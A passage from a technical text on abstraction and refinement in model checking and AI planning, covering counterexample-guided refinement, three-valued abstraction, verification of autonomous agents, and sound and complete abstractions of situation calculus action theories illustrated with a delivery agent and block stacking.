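3. If it fails, follow the counterexample through the concrete system. If a concrete run matches it, report the run and stop.
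4. If no concrete run matches, split the abstract state where the path breaks off, so that dead-end and bad states are apart. Return to step 2.

An example for step 1 is a program with variables x and y that range from 0 to 2 and the branching conditions x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine possible pairs of values fall into five groups. For instance, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the same group because each condition has the same truth value for both.

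If the concrete system is finite, the procedure always stops, because each split adds an abstract state and there can never be more abstract states than concrete ones. It ends with a proof or a genuine counterexample, provided that a single path or loop is enough to refute the property. Some ACTL* formulas need more than one run to refute. For example, refuting "either every next state is red or every next state is green" takes two runs, one whose next state is not red and one whose next state is not green.

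The best way to separate the dead-end states from the bad ones leaves the fewest abstract states. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. The difficulty comes from irrelevant states, which can go on either side. When there are none, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the unique coarsest split. Their implementation puts all irrelevant states with the bad ones and uses that algorithm. This approach always removes the counterexample but may create more abstract states than necessary.

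A false alarm can also come from the way the abstraction is built. Computing the exact abstraction of a large system often takes too much computation, so tools abstract each component first and then combine the results. Clarke and colleagues show the effect with a light and a car, and merging green and yellow gives a simple version of their example. The light may now stay in any colour for a while. The car may start or keep driving only if the light was green one step earlier, so it is never driving when the light is red.

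If we combine the light and the car and then merge green and yellow, the car still never drives on red in the abstract system, because only yellow leads to red and the car has always stopped after yellow. If we instead merge green and yellow into one state, "go", before combining, the abstract light can change from "go" to red, and the abstract car can drive after "go" because "go" includes green. Both can happen in the same step, so the combined system can reach a state in which the light is red and the car is driving.

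### The industrial experiment

Clarke and colleagues built the procedure into the model checker NuSMV and compared it with a version of NuSMV that only drops variables that cannot affect the property. Their method was faster on all seven hardware designs they tested, which had 37 properties in total. The largest speedup was on an industrial design with 190 variables, where the running time fell from 617 to 15. On a model of the PCI bus, which connects the parts of a computer, it fell from 2,343 to 546, and on two small designs it hardly changed.

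They measured memory in nodes of the decision diagrams that NuSMV uses to represent sets of states. They describe the saving during model checking as an order of magnitude, but in their own figures the method saved that much on only one design. On the other six, it needed between about a half and a seventh of the nodes.

The main test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor, described in about 61,500 lines of a hardware language. The aim was to check the transactions on its buses. Engineers had already removed the data path and the units irrelevant to these transactions, which left about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements) and 350 variables. Neither the improved NuSMV nor another leading model checker could handle this reduced design. The new program abstracted 144 variables, finished after three refinements and found a previously unnoticed bug.

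The experiment shows that the loop can succeed where direct checking fails, and that a few refinements may be enough. It does not show that the method can handle a whole chip without help, because the design was first reduced by hand. A proof about the reduced design holds for the full processor only if the reduction kept every behaviour that matters on the buses.

Engineers can also write the smaller system themselves. Ishibashi and Ogata (2026), in *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, did this for the sliding window protocol, which sends several messages before the first receipt comes back. With larger windows and channels, it has too many states to check directly. They model-checked a very simple protocol and showed that it simulates a medium-sized one, which in turn simulates the sliding window protocol. Simulations compose, so what they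 proved about the simple protocol applies to the sliding window protocol.

They had to find the simulation relations by hand. They checked them one kind of move at a time, using symbols in place of arbitrary values, so they never had to list the states of the larger protocols. Their definition lets the simpler protocol match one move with several moves or with none.

### Which verdicts transfer

If a universal property holds in the abstract system, it also holds in the concrete one, and if an existential property fails in the abstract system, it also fails in the concrete one. For example, no run of the abstract system has two red states in a row, so no run of the light does either. The reverse inferences can fail, since the abstract system has a run that never returns to red and the light has none.

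A property that mixes A and E can be true in the abstract system and false for the real light, or the reverse. "From every state, the light can avoid red in the next step", or A G E X ¬red, is true in the abstract system because go can move to itself. It is false for the real light because yellow leads only to red. "The light can reach a state that is not red and from which red must come next", or E F (¬red ∧ A X red), is false in the abstract system but true for the real light, which can reach yellow.

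*The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) studies how CTL properties, including mixed ones, change as an abstraction becomes finer. It writes ◇p for "p is true in some refinement of the current abstraction" and □p for "p is true in all of them", where p is any CTL property and a system counts as a refinement of itself. For a universal property, p → □p holds, because the property stays true once it is true. This rule does not hold for every CTL property, and the paper looks for the rules that do.

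The rule ◇□p → □◇p holds across all finite abstractions of one system. If some refinement makes p permanently true, then every refinement can be refined further until p is true, because any two finite abstractions of the same system have a common finite refinement. To prove that two properties hold together, one can therefore look, for each property, for a separate refinement that makes it permanently true.

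If the concrete system also counts as one of its own refinements, we get a second rule, □◇p → ◇□p. When p can always be made true by refining further, p is true in the concrete system, because refinement ends there.

Piribauer and Zschuppe proved that some systems obey no rules beyond the general laws that hold for any refinement relation. Part of the proof is a CTL formula, which they call a switch, that refinement can make true and false again without limit. Their system has infinitely many groups of paths, and the switch is on if, in some group, exactly one path has been separated from the others. Separating a second path in that group turns the switch off, and there is always another group in which to start again.

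So a mixed property that holds in ten successive refinements may still fail in the eleventh. No general rule about when to stop can extend CEGAR to all of CTL. The result does not rule out such a rule for particular systems or types of formula that are more constrained. The proof also requires infinite systems, since a finite system has only finitely many abstractions.

### A third answer

Another way to handle mixed properties is to let the model checker return "don't know". Shoham and Grumberg, in *A Game-Based Framework for CTL Counterexamples and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement* (2003), do this for all of CTL. Their abstract system has two kinds of moves, like the specifications of Larsen and Thomsen. A may move goes from one abstract state to another if at least one concrete state in the first has a move into the second, and a must move does so if every concrete state in the first has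 one.

May moves include everything the concrete system can do, and must moves include only what it can certainly do. As in those specifications, A X φ is proved true if φ is true after every may move, and E X φ is proved true if φ is true after some must move. The abstract system can also refute a formula: A X φ is false if φ is false after some must move, and E X φ is false if φ is false after every may move. Otherwise, the answer is "don't know".

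In the two-state traffic light, the move from red to go is a must move because red contains only one concrete state. Go combines green and yellow. Its moves to itself and to red are only may moves, because green can make only the first and yellow only the second.

| Property | Light | Abstract system, two values | Abstract system, three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red never lasts two steps: A G (red → A X ¬red) | true | true | true |
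| The second state is red: A X red | false | false | false |
| Red always comes again: A G A F red | true | false | don't know |
| The light can avoid red forever from some point on: E F E G ¬red | false | true | don't know |
| From every state, the light can avoid red in the next step: A G E X ¬red | false | true | don't know |
| The light can reach a state that is not red and from which red must come next: E F (¬red ∧ A X red) | true | false | don't know |

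With two truth values, four of the six answers are wrong for the light. With three, every "true" and every "false" carries over to the light, whatever the form of the property. The procedure then refines the abstraction only if the answer is "don't know", looking for the cause of that answer rather than for a spurious counterexample. *Don't Know in the µ-Calculus* (Grumberg, Lange and colleagues, 2005) extended the approach to the μ-calculus and proved that the loop always ends with "true" or "false" if the concrete system is finite.

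Refinement can also lose answers. Suppose a light turns green after red by day and flashes yellow after red by night. One abstract state contains both red states, and another contains green and flashing yellow. Both red states have a move into the second abstract state, so the model has a must move from the first abstract state to the second, and "the light can leave red" is true. If we split the second abstract state into green and flashing yellow, neither half can be reached from both red states, so the must move disappears and the answer becomes "don't know".

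Shoham and Grumberg's *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL* solves this with hyper-transitions, must moves that lead to a set of abstract states, so refinement never loses a definite answer. In the example, red has a must move to the set that contains both halves, so the property stays true.

Tools for ordinary transition systems don't apply directly to three-valued abstractions, since both the models and the algorithms are different. Grumberg, in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, considers three-valued abstraction worth the effort, and gives systems made of several components as an example. Each component can serve as a three-valued abstraction of the whole system. If checking one component gives "true" or "false", that answer holds for the whole system. If every component gives "don't know", the program combines only the parts that caused this answer.

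### An agent in an environment that can report anything

The environment is often the hardest part of an autonomous system to model. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues (2016) therefore check the agent's decision-making part on its own. This part is a belief–desire–intention program, which turns perceptions into beliefs, uses its beliefs and goals to choose plans, and carries out those plans as intentions. The model checker runs the program itself instead of a model of it. A very simple environment replaces the sensors, motors and physical world, and at each step it may return any combination of the perceptions that the program can handle.

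This unconstrained environment is an abstraction in the same sense as the two-state light. It can produce any perception that a real environment can, so the agent in the unconstrained environment simulates the agent in the real one. Related states must agree on the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. If a universal property of these holds for all possible perceptions, it also holds on a real road or in a real building.

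In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2017), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues applied the approach to vehicles that drive close behind one another in a convoy. A vehicle that wants to join asks the convoy's leader for permission. They proved, among other properties, that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed.

The proof covers only the vehicle's belief that the leader has agreed. To conclude that no vehicle joins without permission, we must also assume that the vehicle forms this belief only after the leader has agreed. A forged message or a fault in the radio software could break that assumption without invalidating the proof. Kamali and colleagues checked the timing of the manoeuvres separately, on a simplified model of the convoy in the model checker Uppaal.

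An environment that can report anything also causes false alarms. "A vehicle with permission eventually joins" fails because the environment may never report that the lane change is complete. An existential property can hold in the model but not on a real road, since the run in which the vehicle joins may depend on perceptions that no real road would produce. The number of cases also grows quickly, with ten possible perceptions giving 1,024 combinations at every step.

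The remedy for all three problems is to restrict what the environment may report, for example by ruling out contradictory perceptions or by requiring that every lane change eventually ends. The proof then covers only real environments that keep to the restriction. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, therefore write the restriction in a formal language and generate from it both the environment for the model checker and a monitor that runs alongside the finished agent and raises an alarm when the real environment breaks the restriction.

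## A delivery agent described at two levels of detail

The two-state traffic light can be used to show that something never happens, but it is a poor basis for planning. A plan is a run that reaches a goal, and an abstract system that simulates the real one may have runs that the real one lacks. If an agent plans with a simplified description, the real system must also be able to do whatever the description allows. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance worked out the conditions for this in *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2017), with an agent that delivers shipments as their example, and later expanded the paper for a journal.

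### Two theories of one delivery

Shipment 123 is at a warehouse and has to go to a café. The agent can choose among three routes.

| Route | From | Through | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | warehouse (W) | L1 | L2 |
| B | L2 | L3 | café |
| C | L2 | L4 | café |

The high-level theory covers only the choice of routes and the delivery itself. Its action takeRoute(x, r, o, d) moves shipment x from o to d by route r, and deliver(x) hands the shipment over. The precondition axioms are

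Poss(takeRoute(x, r, o, d), s) ≡ o ≠ d ∧ At(x, o, s) ∧ Route(r, o, d, s) ∧ (r = B → ¬Priority(x, s))

Poss(deliver(x), s) ≡ ∃l (Dest(x, l, s) ∧ At(x, l, s)).

The agent can therefore take a shipment only from the shipment's current location, cannot send a priority shipment by route B, and can deliver only at the destination. Initially, shipment 123 is at the warehouse, its destination is the café, and the three routes exist. The theory does not specify whether 123 has priority.

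The low-level theory describes the same work road by road. The agent can take a shipment along one road, unload it and get a signature for it. The axiom for roads is

In situation s, the agent can take shipment x along road t from o to d exactly when o and d are different places, x is at o, t connects o to d, t is open, and, if d is L3, the weather is not bad and x is not an express shipment: Poss(takeRoad(x, t, o, d), s) ≡ o ≠ d ∧ At(x, o, s) ∧ Road(t, o, d, s) ∧ ¬Closed(t, s) ∧ (d = L3 → ¬(BadWeather(s) ∨ Express(x, s))).

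The last condition keeps express shipments away from L3, and in bad weather it keeps all shipments away. The agent can unload a shipment only at its destination and can get a signature only after unloading. Initially the weather is good, 123 is an express shipment, and one road, e, is closed. No action changes the weather or the closures, and every stretch of every route still has an open road.

The example also depends on a shipment being in only one place at a time, which neither theory states. If 123 could be at both the warehouse and L1, then driving it through L1 to L2 would remove it from both places, while the high-level action would remove it only from the warehouse. We add this assumption to both theories, and also assume that 123 starts undelivered.

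### The refinement mapping

The refinement mapping m connects the two theories. For route A, the low-level program is

m(takeRoute(x, A, o, d)) = Route(A, o, d)?; πt.takeRoad(x, t, o, L1); πt′.takeRoad(x, t′, L1, d).

The program for route A tests that the route leads from o to d, then picks any usable road to L1 and any usable road from there to d. The programs for routes B and C go through L3 and L4 in the same way.

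| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| deliver(x) | unload(x); getSignature(x) |
| Delivered(x) | Unloaded(x) ∧ Signed(x) |
| Priority(x) | BadWeather ∨ Express(x) |
| At(x, l), Dest(x, l), Route(r, o, d) | the low-level fluents with the same meaning |

We translate a longer formula by replacing each fluent in it. "Every shipment bound for the café is delivered" becomes "every shipment bound for the café is unloaded and signed for". A high-level fluent can stand for a combination of low-level fluents. Priority stands for a combination of two, under which every shipment has priority in bad weather.

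### The three conditions

To compare a model of the high-level theory with a model of the low-level theory, we can treat each complete run of the program m(A) as a single move labelled A. Both models are then transition systems with the same labels, and the mapping provides a common set of facts. A relation B between high-level and low-level situations is an m-bisimulation if every pair (s, t) in B meets three conditions:

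1. The situations agree on the high-level fluents: F holds in s exactly when m(F) holds in t.
2. If the high-level action A is executable in s, then m(A) has a complete run from t to some t′ such that (do(A, s), t′) is in B.
3. If m(A) has a complete run from t to t′, then A is executable in s, and (do(A, s), t′) is in B.

Here A is an action with particular arguments, such as deliver(123). The second condition (high-to-low) requires the detailed system to match the simplified one, and the third (low-to-high) requires the reverse. Two models are m-bisimilar if some m-bisimulation pairs their initial situations.

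Let α be a sequence of high-level actions and φ a high-level formula about a single situation. If a high-level model and a low-level model are m-bisimilar, then α is executable in the high-level model and ends with φ true if and only if m(α), the programs for the actions of α run one after another, has a complete run in the low-level model that ends with m(φ) true.

In the proof, conditions 2 and 3 let us follow α one action at a time in either direction, and each step ends in a pair that is also in B. The two final situations agree on each high-level fluent by condition 1, and induction on the structure of φ extends this agreement to all of φ. The formula can include quantified phrases such as "every shipment" or "some route" because Banihashemi and colleagues assume that both theories have the same objects.

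The compound moves form an ordinary transition system, so the results about bisimilar systems apply to them too, and properties that mix "every" and "some" carry over. For example, if shipment 123 is delivered or can still be delivered after every sequence of high-level actions in the high-level model, the same is true in the low-level model after every sequence of complete refinements.

### Shipment 123's route to the café

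The high-level theory guarantees that the agent can deliver 123 by taking route A, then route C, then making the delivery. The plan works whether or not 123 has priority, because any shipment may use route C. The mapping turns the plan's three actions into six.

| High-level action | Low-level actions | Shipment 123 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| takeRoute(123, A, W, L2) | road a to L1, road b to L2 | at L2 |
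| takeRoute(123, C, L2, café) | road f to L4, road g to the café | at the café |
| deliver(123) | unload, get signature | unloaded and signed for, so delivered |

The high-level theory does not determine whether the sequence "route A, route B, deliver" is executable. It is executable in the models in which shipment 123 has no priority and not in the others. At the low level the sequence has no refinement, because shipment 123 is express and is not allowed to go to L3.

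### Breaking one half at a time

We can show what each half of the relation contributes by changing the high-level theory so that only one half fails. We first add to the high-level theory the facts that 123 has priority and that the three routes are the only ones, so that it agrees with the low-level theory about both sequences.

| | Route A, route C, deliver | Route A, route B, deliver | Condition that fails |
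|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level theory | has a refinement | has no refinement | |
| High-level theory | executable | not executable | none |
| Same, without the rule on priority shipments | executable | executable | 2 (high to low) |
| Same, with route C forbidden | not executable | not executable | 3 (low to high) |

Suppose the designer leaves out the rule against sending priority shipments by route B. The high-level theory now guarantees two plans, and a planner may return the one through route B. The agent takes shipment 123 to L2 and finds it may not use any road to L3. Condition 2 fails because the high-level action is executable but its program has no complete run.

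The low-to-high half still holds, since anything the low-level agent can do by refining high-level actions has a high-level match. If a sequence of actions is impossible in this weaker theory, the agent cannot carry out any refinement of it. The weaker theory is related to the detailed one as the two-state system was to the traffic light. Some planners drop preconditions on purpose for this reason. ABSTRIPS, from 1974, first plans without the less important preconditions, then uses the result to guide its search for a real plan, which it still has to check against all the preconditions.

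Now suppose the designer keeps the priority rule and forbids route C. This change only removes high-level actions, so every plan that the high-level theory guarantees can still be carried out, and condition 2 holds. But 123 is not allowed to take route B either, so the theory implies that 123 can never reach the café. The low-level agent can drive it there by roads f and g. Condition 3 fails because the program for route C has a complete run even though the corresponding high-level action is not executable.

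With the first failure, the agent may set out on a plan that it cannot finish. With the second, it never commits to work it cannot do, but it may refuse work it could do. A safety proof can also be wrong about the low-level agent in the second case. Without route C, the high-level theory implies that no shipment ever goes through L4, but the low-level agent can take 123 there.

Other researchers have since defined the two halves as separate relations, m-simulation and m-back-simulation, though Banihashemi and colleagues consider the combined relation simpler and more intuitive.

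### Sound and complete abstraction

The conditions so far compare one model with one model, but each theory can have many. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore define two relations between theories:

- The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every model of the low-level theory is m-bisimilar to some model of the high-level theory.
- It is a complete abstraction if every model of the high-level theory is m-bisimilar to some model of the low-level theory.

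Soundness and completeness both require all three bisimulation conditions for each pair of models, although they are easily confused with the two halves of the bisimulation. They differ in which theory's models must all have a partner, and this determines which conclusions carry over.

| What we know | If the abstraction is sound | If it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| The high-level theory guarantees that a sequence reaches a goal | some refinement of it reaches the translated goal | nothing follows |
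| The high-level theory rules a sequence out | no refinement of it can run | nothing follows |
| The low-level theory guarantees that some refinement of a sequence reaches a goal | nothing follows | the high-level theory guarantees it too |
| The low-level theory rules out every refinement of a sequence | nothing follows | the high-level theory rules it out too |

The first row matters most for planning. By soundness, every model of the low-level theory is m-bisimilar to some high-level model. The plan works in that high-level model because it works in all of them. By the theorem on m-bisimilar models, some refinement of the plan then works in the original low-level model.

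The original high-level theory for shipment 123, which leaves the priority open, is a sound abstraction but not a complete one. In one of its models 123 has no priority, and no low-level model matches this one because 123 is an express shipment in all of them. As a result, the high-level theory allows a delivery by routes A and B that the low-level theory excludes. Adding that 123 has priority does not make the abstraction complete, because the theory lists three routes without stating that there are no others, so in some of its models a fourth route leads straight from the warehouse to the café. Adding that there are no other routes as well makes the abstraction sound and complete.

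An abstraction can also be complete without being sound. Suppose the low-level theory leaves open whether 123 is an express shipment, while 123 has no priority in the high-level theory with its full list of routes. Every high-level model then has a low-level partner in which 123 is an ordinary shipment. The low-level models in which 123 is express have no partner. The high-level theory therefore guarantees every plan that the low-level theory guarantees, but it also guarantees the plan by route B, which fails if 123 is express. A planner can still use such a theory to narrow its search if it checks the result at the low level.

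If an abstraction is sound, its completeness depends only on the initial situations. It is complete if every possible initial situation of the high-level theory agrees with some possible initial situation of the low-level theory on the high-level fluents. A sound abstraction is therefore complete whenever the high-level theory completely specifies its initial situation and the low-level theory is consistent.

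### How to establish soundness

Nobody can go through all the models of a theory one by one. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that an abstraction is sound if and only if the low-level theory implies three things:

1. The translation of every high-level statement about the initial situation is true.
2. After any sequence of refinements of high-level actions, the translated precondition of each high-level action is true exactly when its program has a complete run.
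3. After any such sequence, if the agent then completes the program for some high-level action, the translation of each high-level fluent has the value that the fluent's successor state axiom predicts.

The action deliver illustrates such a proof. Its precondition translates to "the shipment is at its destination". The agent can unload exactly when this holds, and unloading makes it possible to get a signature, so the program can always finish once it has started. When it finishes, the shipment is unloaded and signed for, which is the translation of Delivered. Nothing changes for the other shipments, as the high-level axiom requires.

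For takeRoute, the second requirement depends on which roads are closed. Only e is closed and no action closes another road, so each stretch always has an open road, by induction over all situations. If roads could close during the day, the requirement would fail, because the high-level precondition for a route does not mention closures. A similar logistics example in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) therefore has a high-level fluent for closed routes. One of its routes has one road for the first stretch and two parallel roads for the second, and the translation defines the route as closed if the first road is closed or both parallel roads are.

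The second and third requirements are demanding because they must hold after every sequence of refinements, including sequences that no sensible plan would contain. They need not hold in low-level situations that no sequence of refinements reaches. Theorem provers or, in restricted cases, automatic checkers can be used to prove them.

A designer can use the three requirements to check whether a given high-level theory is sound, but not to find one. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction in the Situation Calculus* (Fang et al., 2025) gives a way to compute the high-level theory from the low-level one and a mapping that someone must supply, if the mapping and its programs obey certain restrictions.

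Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, gave the language model GPT-4o small planning domains and a sentence on the purpose of the abstraction, and asked it to draft a simpler domain. Experts scored the results over five runs of each example. When the model had to drop one detail, such as the view from a hotel room, it got nine of the ten examples right in all five runs. When it had to merge alternative sequences of actions, the experts' average scores for the required changes were between 44% and 70%. Most of the mistakes were in new high-level facts that had to stand for combinations of low-level facts, as Delivered does for the delivery agent. The model did not have to produce a refinement mapping, so the experiment does not show whether any of its domains was a sound abstraction.

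### Carrying out a plan one action at a time

A sound abstraction also makes it much easier to work out a plan in detail. The agent can choose a refinement for each action in turn and never has to change an earlier choice.

To see why, suppose the high-level theory guarantees that the sequence α followed by the action β is executable, and that the agent has carried out α, ending in the low-level situation t. Each step of α has only one high-level outcome, so condition 3 pairs t with the situation do(α, S₀). β is executable in that situation, so by condition 2 the program for β has a complete run from t. This holds whichever refinement of α the agent chose.

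Robots P and Q lack this guarantee because they simulate each other but are not bisimilar. If P is the high-level description of Q and the plan is to pick up and go right, Q may pick up in the way that ends in Blocked. Q must then return to the shelf, if it can, and choose again.

Suppose a plan has ten high-level actions, each with four possible refinements. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to refine the whole plan. An agent that can choose a refinement for each action separately considers at most 40. It may still have to search within a single high-level action, for example to find an open road from L1, but that search is short.

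The resulting plan is a fixed list of low-level actions only if the low-level theory has complete information. Suppose two roads lead from the warehouse to L1, and the low-level theory specifies only that exactly one is closed. Taking route A has a refinement in every model, so the abstraction can still be sound. But the refinement uses one road in some models and the other road in the rest, so no single list of actions works in all of them. The agent has to check which road is open before it chooses. In 2018 Banihashemi and colleagues extended the framework to agents that learn while they act. The abstraction then remains sound as long as the low-level agent, in carrying out a high-level action, learns at least as much as the action reveals in the high-level description.

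### The price of soundness

In a sound abstraction, all ways of carrying out a high-level action must have the same high-level effects. The high-level model has only one situation do(α, S₀), and an m-bisimulation pairs it with every low-level situation in which a refinement of α can end. Condition 1 requires each of these low-level situations to agree with do(α, S₀) on the high-level fluents, so they must also agree with each other.

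This causes no trouble for shipment 123, because the high-level theory does not record which roads the agent used. But suppose one of the roads from the warehouse to L1 has a toll, and the designer adds a high-level fluent TollPaid. Taking route A would make TollPaid true or leave it false, depending on the road. The successor state axiom can predict only one outcome, so no sound abstraction can have both this fluent and this action.

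Banihashemi and colleagues mention two remedies. The designer can use more abstract fluents, which here means leaving out TollPaid, or split the action into one for the toll road and one for the free road. The agent can no longer plan around tolls under the first remedy, and the second requires the high-level theory to describe individual roads again, which it was meant to avoid.

The restriction also excludes high-level actions with uncertain results. If unloading sometimes damages a shipment and the high-level theory has a fluent Damaged, deliver cannot remain a single action. The 2023 version of the framework allows such actions by splitting each one into what the agent does and how the environment reacts.

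Both theories also have the same objects, so the high-level theory can represent twenty shipments as one load only if the low-level theory also has a name for the load. Banihashemi and colleagues leave merging objects in this way to future work.

### Inside a refinement

The three conditions compare the two systems only before and after a complete run of a program. In the high-level model that matches the real map, shipment 123 is always at the warehouse, at L2 or at the café. This is false when the shipment is on road b, having just left L1, and no high-level situation corresponds to that moment.

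An engineer cannot use the high-level facts about locations to prove the safety requirement that a shipment never enters L4, because L4 does not appear in them. The engineer can prove that the shipment never takes route C, but must then check in the mapping that no other program passes through L4. Similarly, a shipment that the agent has unloaded but nobody has signed for is not yet delivered at the high level, and the theory has no fluent for its being on the pavement.

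The agent can also get stuck partway through a program. Suppose the program for route C lets the agent go through either L4 or a yard from which no open road leads to the café. Condition 2 holds because the program has a complete run through L4. Condition 3 does not apply to the run into the yard because that run never finishes. The two models are therefore still m-bisimilar, even though an agent that chooses the yard is stuck there. The guarantee that the agent never has to backtrack applies only between high-level actions, after each program has finished.

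Banihashemi and colleagues (2023) state two extra conditions on the mapping for dealing with dead ends. The stricter one requires that whenever a high-level action can be carried out at all, every run of its program eventually finishes, so the agent can follow the program without thinking ahead. The weaker one requires only that the agent has a way of choosing that is certain to finish the program. The route with the yard violates the stricter condition but meets the weaker one, because the agent can always choose L4.

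An m-bisimulation also places no requirement on low-level behaviour that is not part of any refinement. The agent in the example can ask for a second signature after a delivery, since the only precondition for asking is that the shipment is unloaded, but no high-level action represents this second request. A high-level proof that the agent never does something therefore covers the detailed agent only if that agent acts only by refining high-level actions.

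### Describing what the agent is doing

The mapping can also be used in reverse, to describe the agent's detailed behaviour to a manager or customer in high-level terms. For example, driving 123 along roads a and b is reported as taking route A. The high-level theory then implies that 123 is at L2 and that a delivery cannot come next.

Reading the mapping backwards works only if it gives one answer. Suppose that high-level action A stands for "C or D" and action B for "D or E", where C, D and E are low-level actions. When an observer sees D, the agent may have done A or B. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that the high-level description is unique under three conditions:

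1. A complete refinement of one high-level action is never also a refinement, or the beginning of one, of another action.
2. A complete refinement of an action cannot continue into a longer refinement of the same action.
3. Every refinement contains at least one low-level action.

While an action is still in progress, the observer describes only the longest part of the history that consists of complete refinements. After roads a, b and f, the description is "route A", and road f is the start of an unfinished action. The rest is guaranteed to be the start of a high-level action only if everything the agent can do at the low level is part of some refinement. The delivery agent violates this condition, because a second signature does not begin any high-level action. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest a weaker condition for such cases. The designer writes a program for the low-level agent's permitted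 behaviour, and only what this program can produce has to fit the high-level actions.

Predictions of the next action depend on completeness. With 123 at L2, the original high-level theory allows both route B and route C. The low-level theory excludes route B for an express shipment, so a manager relying on the high-level theory would consider a route the agent cannot take. Adding the fact that 123 has priority to the high-level theory rules out route B.

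If the low-level theory has incomplete information, the same low-level actions may have different high-level descriptions in different models. An observer then has to track all the descriptions or restrict the mapping further, and the framework does not yet include a method for doing so.

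## A block-stacking agent and the case for weaker relations

The delivery agent has one shipment and one map, but planners often face a family of similar problems. Generalized planning looks for a single plan that solves all of them. For example, the plan "while something is on block A, take the top block off the tower and put it on the table" clears A however many blocks the tower has.

Cui, Liu and Luo (2021), in *A Uniform Abstraction Framework for Generalized Planning*, adapted the framework of Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance to such families. The central requirement of that framework is m-bisimulation, in which a single relation matches the two levels step by step in both directions. Cui, Liu and Luo considered this stronger than their results needed and replaced it with two one-way relations. Banihashemi and colleagues have defended the original requirement.

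### Clearing a tower on a limited battery

Cui and colleagues' agent has to remove every block above A. It can unstack a block from the one below, drop the block it is holding, and charge its battery. The battery level is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the agent can unstack only if the level is at least 10. Unstacking uses 1 or 2 units, depending on the block's weight, and dropping uses 1. Charging restores the level to 100.

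The theory does not fix the number of blocks, so each of its models is a different tower, and a plan that provably works in every model works for every tower.

An action in the situation calculus has only one outcome, but unstacking has two possible costs. The theory therefore contains an action unstack(x, y, η) that costs exactly η units. The expression unstack(x, y) is short for the program πη.unstack(x, y, η), which picks a possible value of η.

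The high-level theory describes the tower only through n(x), the number of blocks above x. Its other number-valued fluent is the battery level, and its two actions are clearablock(x) and charge.

| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| n(x) | #y.on⁺(y, x), the number of blocks y above x |
| clearablock(x) | a program that picks a block y resting on x or on some block above x, takes y off and drops it |
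| charge, battery level | the same |

Here on⁺(y, x) means y is somewhere above x. Cui and colleagues had to add counting and "somewhere above" to the language, and they assume there are only finitely many objects apart from numbers.

This program solves the high-level problem:

[(n(A) > 0 ∧ battery ≥ 10)?; clearablock(A) | (battery < 10)?; charge]\*; (n(A) = 0)?

The published version lacks the final test. Without it the program could stop too early, because δ\* may end after any number of rounds, including none.

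Suppose C is on B, B is on A, and the battery level is 10.

| High-level action | Low-level actions | n(A) afterwards | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 2 | 10 |
| clearablock(A) | unstack C, drop C | 1 | 7 or 8 |
| charge | charge | 1 | 100 |
| clearablock(A) | unstack B, drop B | 0 | 97 or 98 |

With a taller tower, the agent could remove between 31 and 46 blocks on a full battery before it had to charge again.

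The framework of Banihashemi and colleagues cannot relate these two theories. It requires both levels to have the same objects, but Cui and colleagues match a low-level model with the blocks A, B and C to a high-level model whose only block is A. It also requires each high-level action to have a single high-level outcome, but clearablock lowers the battery level by either 2 or 3.

### Weak and strong solutions

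Cui and colleagues define a generalized planning problem as an action theory, a goal and a trajectory constraint, which is a condition on infinite runs. The constraint matters when an action can fail. If an agent may miss when it tries to pick up a block, "pick up until you hold the block" could go on forever. A fairness constraint rules this out by requiring that an action performed infinitely often has each of its possible outcomes infinitely often.

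A plan is a Golog program. It is a weak solution if, in every model, at least one of its runs ends with the goal true. Picking up once is a weak solution. A strong solution must meet three conditions in every model:

1. It has no infinite run that satisfies the trajectory constraint.
2. Whenever it finishes, the goal is true.
3. At least one of its runs finishes.

Under fairness, repeating the pick-up action until the agent holds the block is a strong solution. The definition allows runs that get stuck partway because a test fails or the next action cannot be executed.

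### The two one-way relations

Take a high-level model, a low-level model and a refinement mapping m. A relation B between their situations is an m-simulation if it pairs the two initial situations and meets four conditions, the first three for every pair (s, t) in B:

1. The situations agree on the high-level fluents.
2. For every high-level action A, the program m(A) has no infinite run from t that satisfies the low-level constraint.
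3. If m(A) has a complete run from t to t′, then A has an execution from s to some s′ with (s′, t′) in B.
4. If an infinite sequence of high-level actions has an infinite refinement that satisfies the low-level constraint, then the sequence also has an infinite execution in the high-level model that satisfies the high-level constraint.

An m-back-simulation has the same first two conditions as an m-simulation and reverses the other two. Every execution of A from s must have a matching complete run of m(A) from t, and every infinite high-level execution that satisfies the high-level constraint must have an infinite refinement that satisfies the low-level constraint. The low-level model therefore has to match the high-level one, which is the opposite of an m-simulation.

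Conditions 2 and 4 have no counterpart in m-bisimulation. Without condition 2, the program for clearablock could let the agent charge any number of times before unstacking, and a high-level plan with one action would then have a refinement that charges forever.

Condition 4 covers runs that are infinite at both levels. Suppose an agent empties a tank by opening a valve, and each opening lowers the level by some positive amount. The high-level theory represents only whether the tank is empty, so in that theory each opening may or may not empty the tank. Under the high-level constraint that a tank the agent keeps draining and never refills is eventually empty, "open the valve until the tank is empty" is a strong solution. But at the low level the tank could go from 1 litre to ½, to ¼ and so on forever. Single steps match in both directions, and only condition 4 fails.

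The remedy is to add a low-level constraint that each opening must drain at least some fixed amount ε, unless it empties a tank that held less than ε. Cui and colleagues proved that, with such a constraint, the high and low levels match for all problems in qualitative numerical planning (QNP), where plans can test only whether a quantity is zero and actions raise or lower quantities by arbitrary amounts.

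### Which solutions carry over

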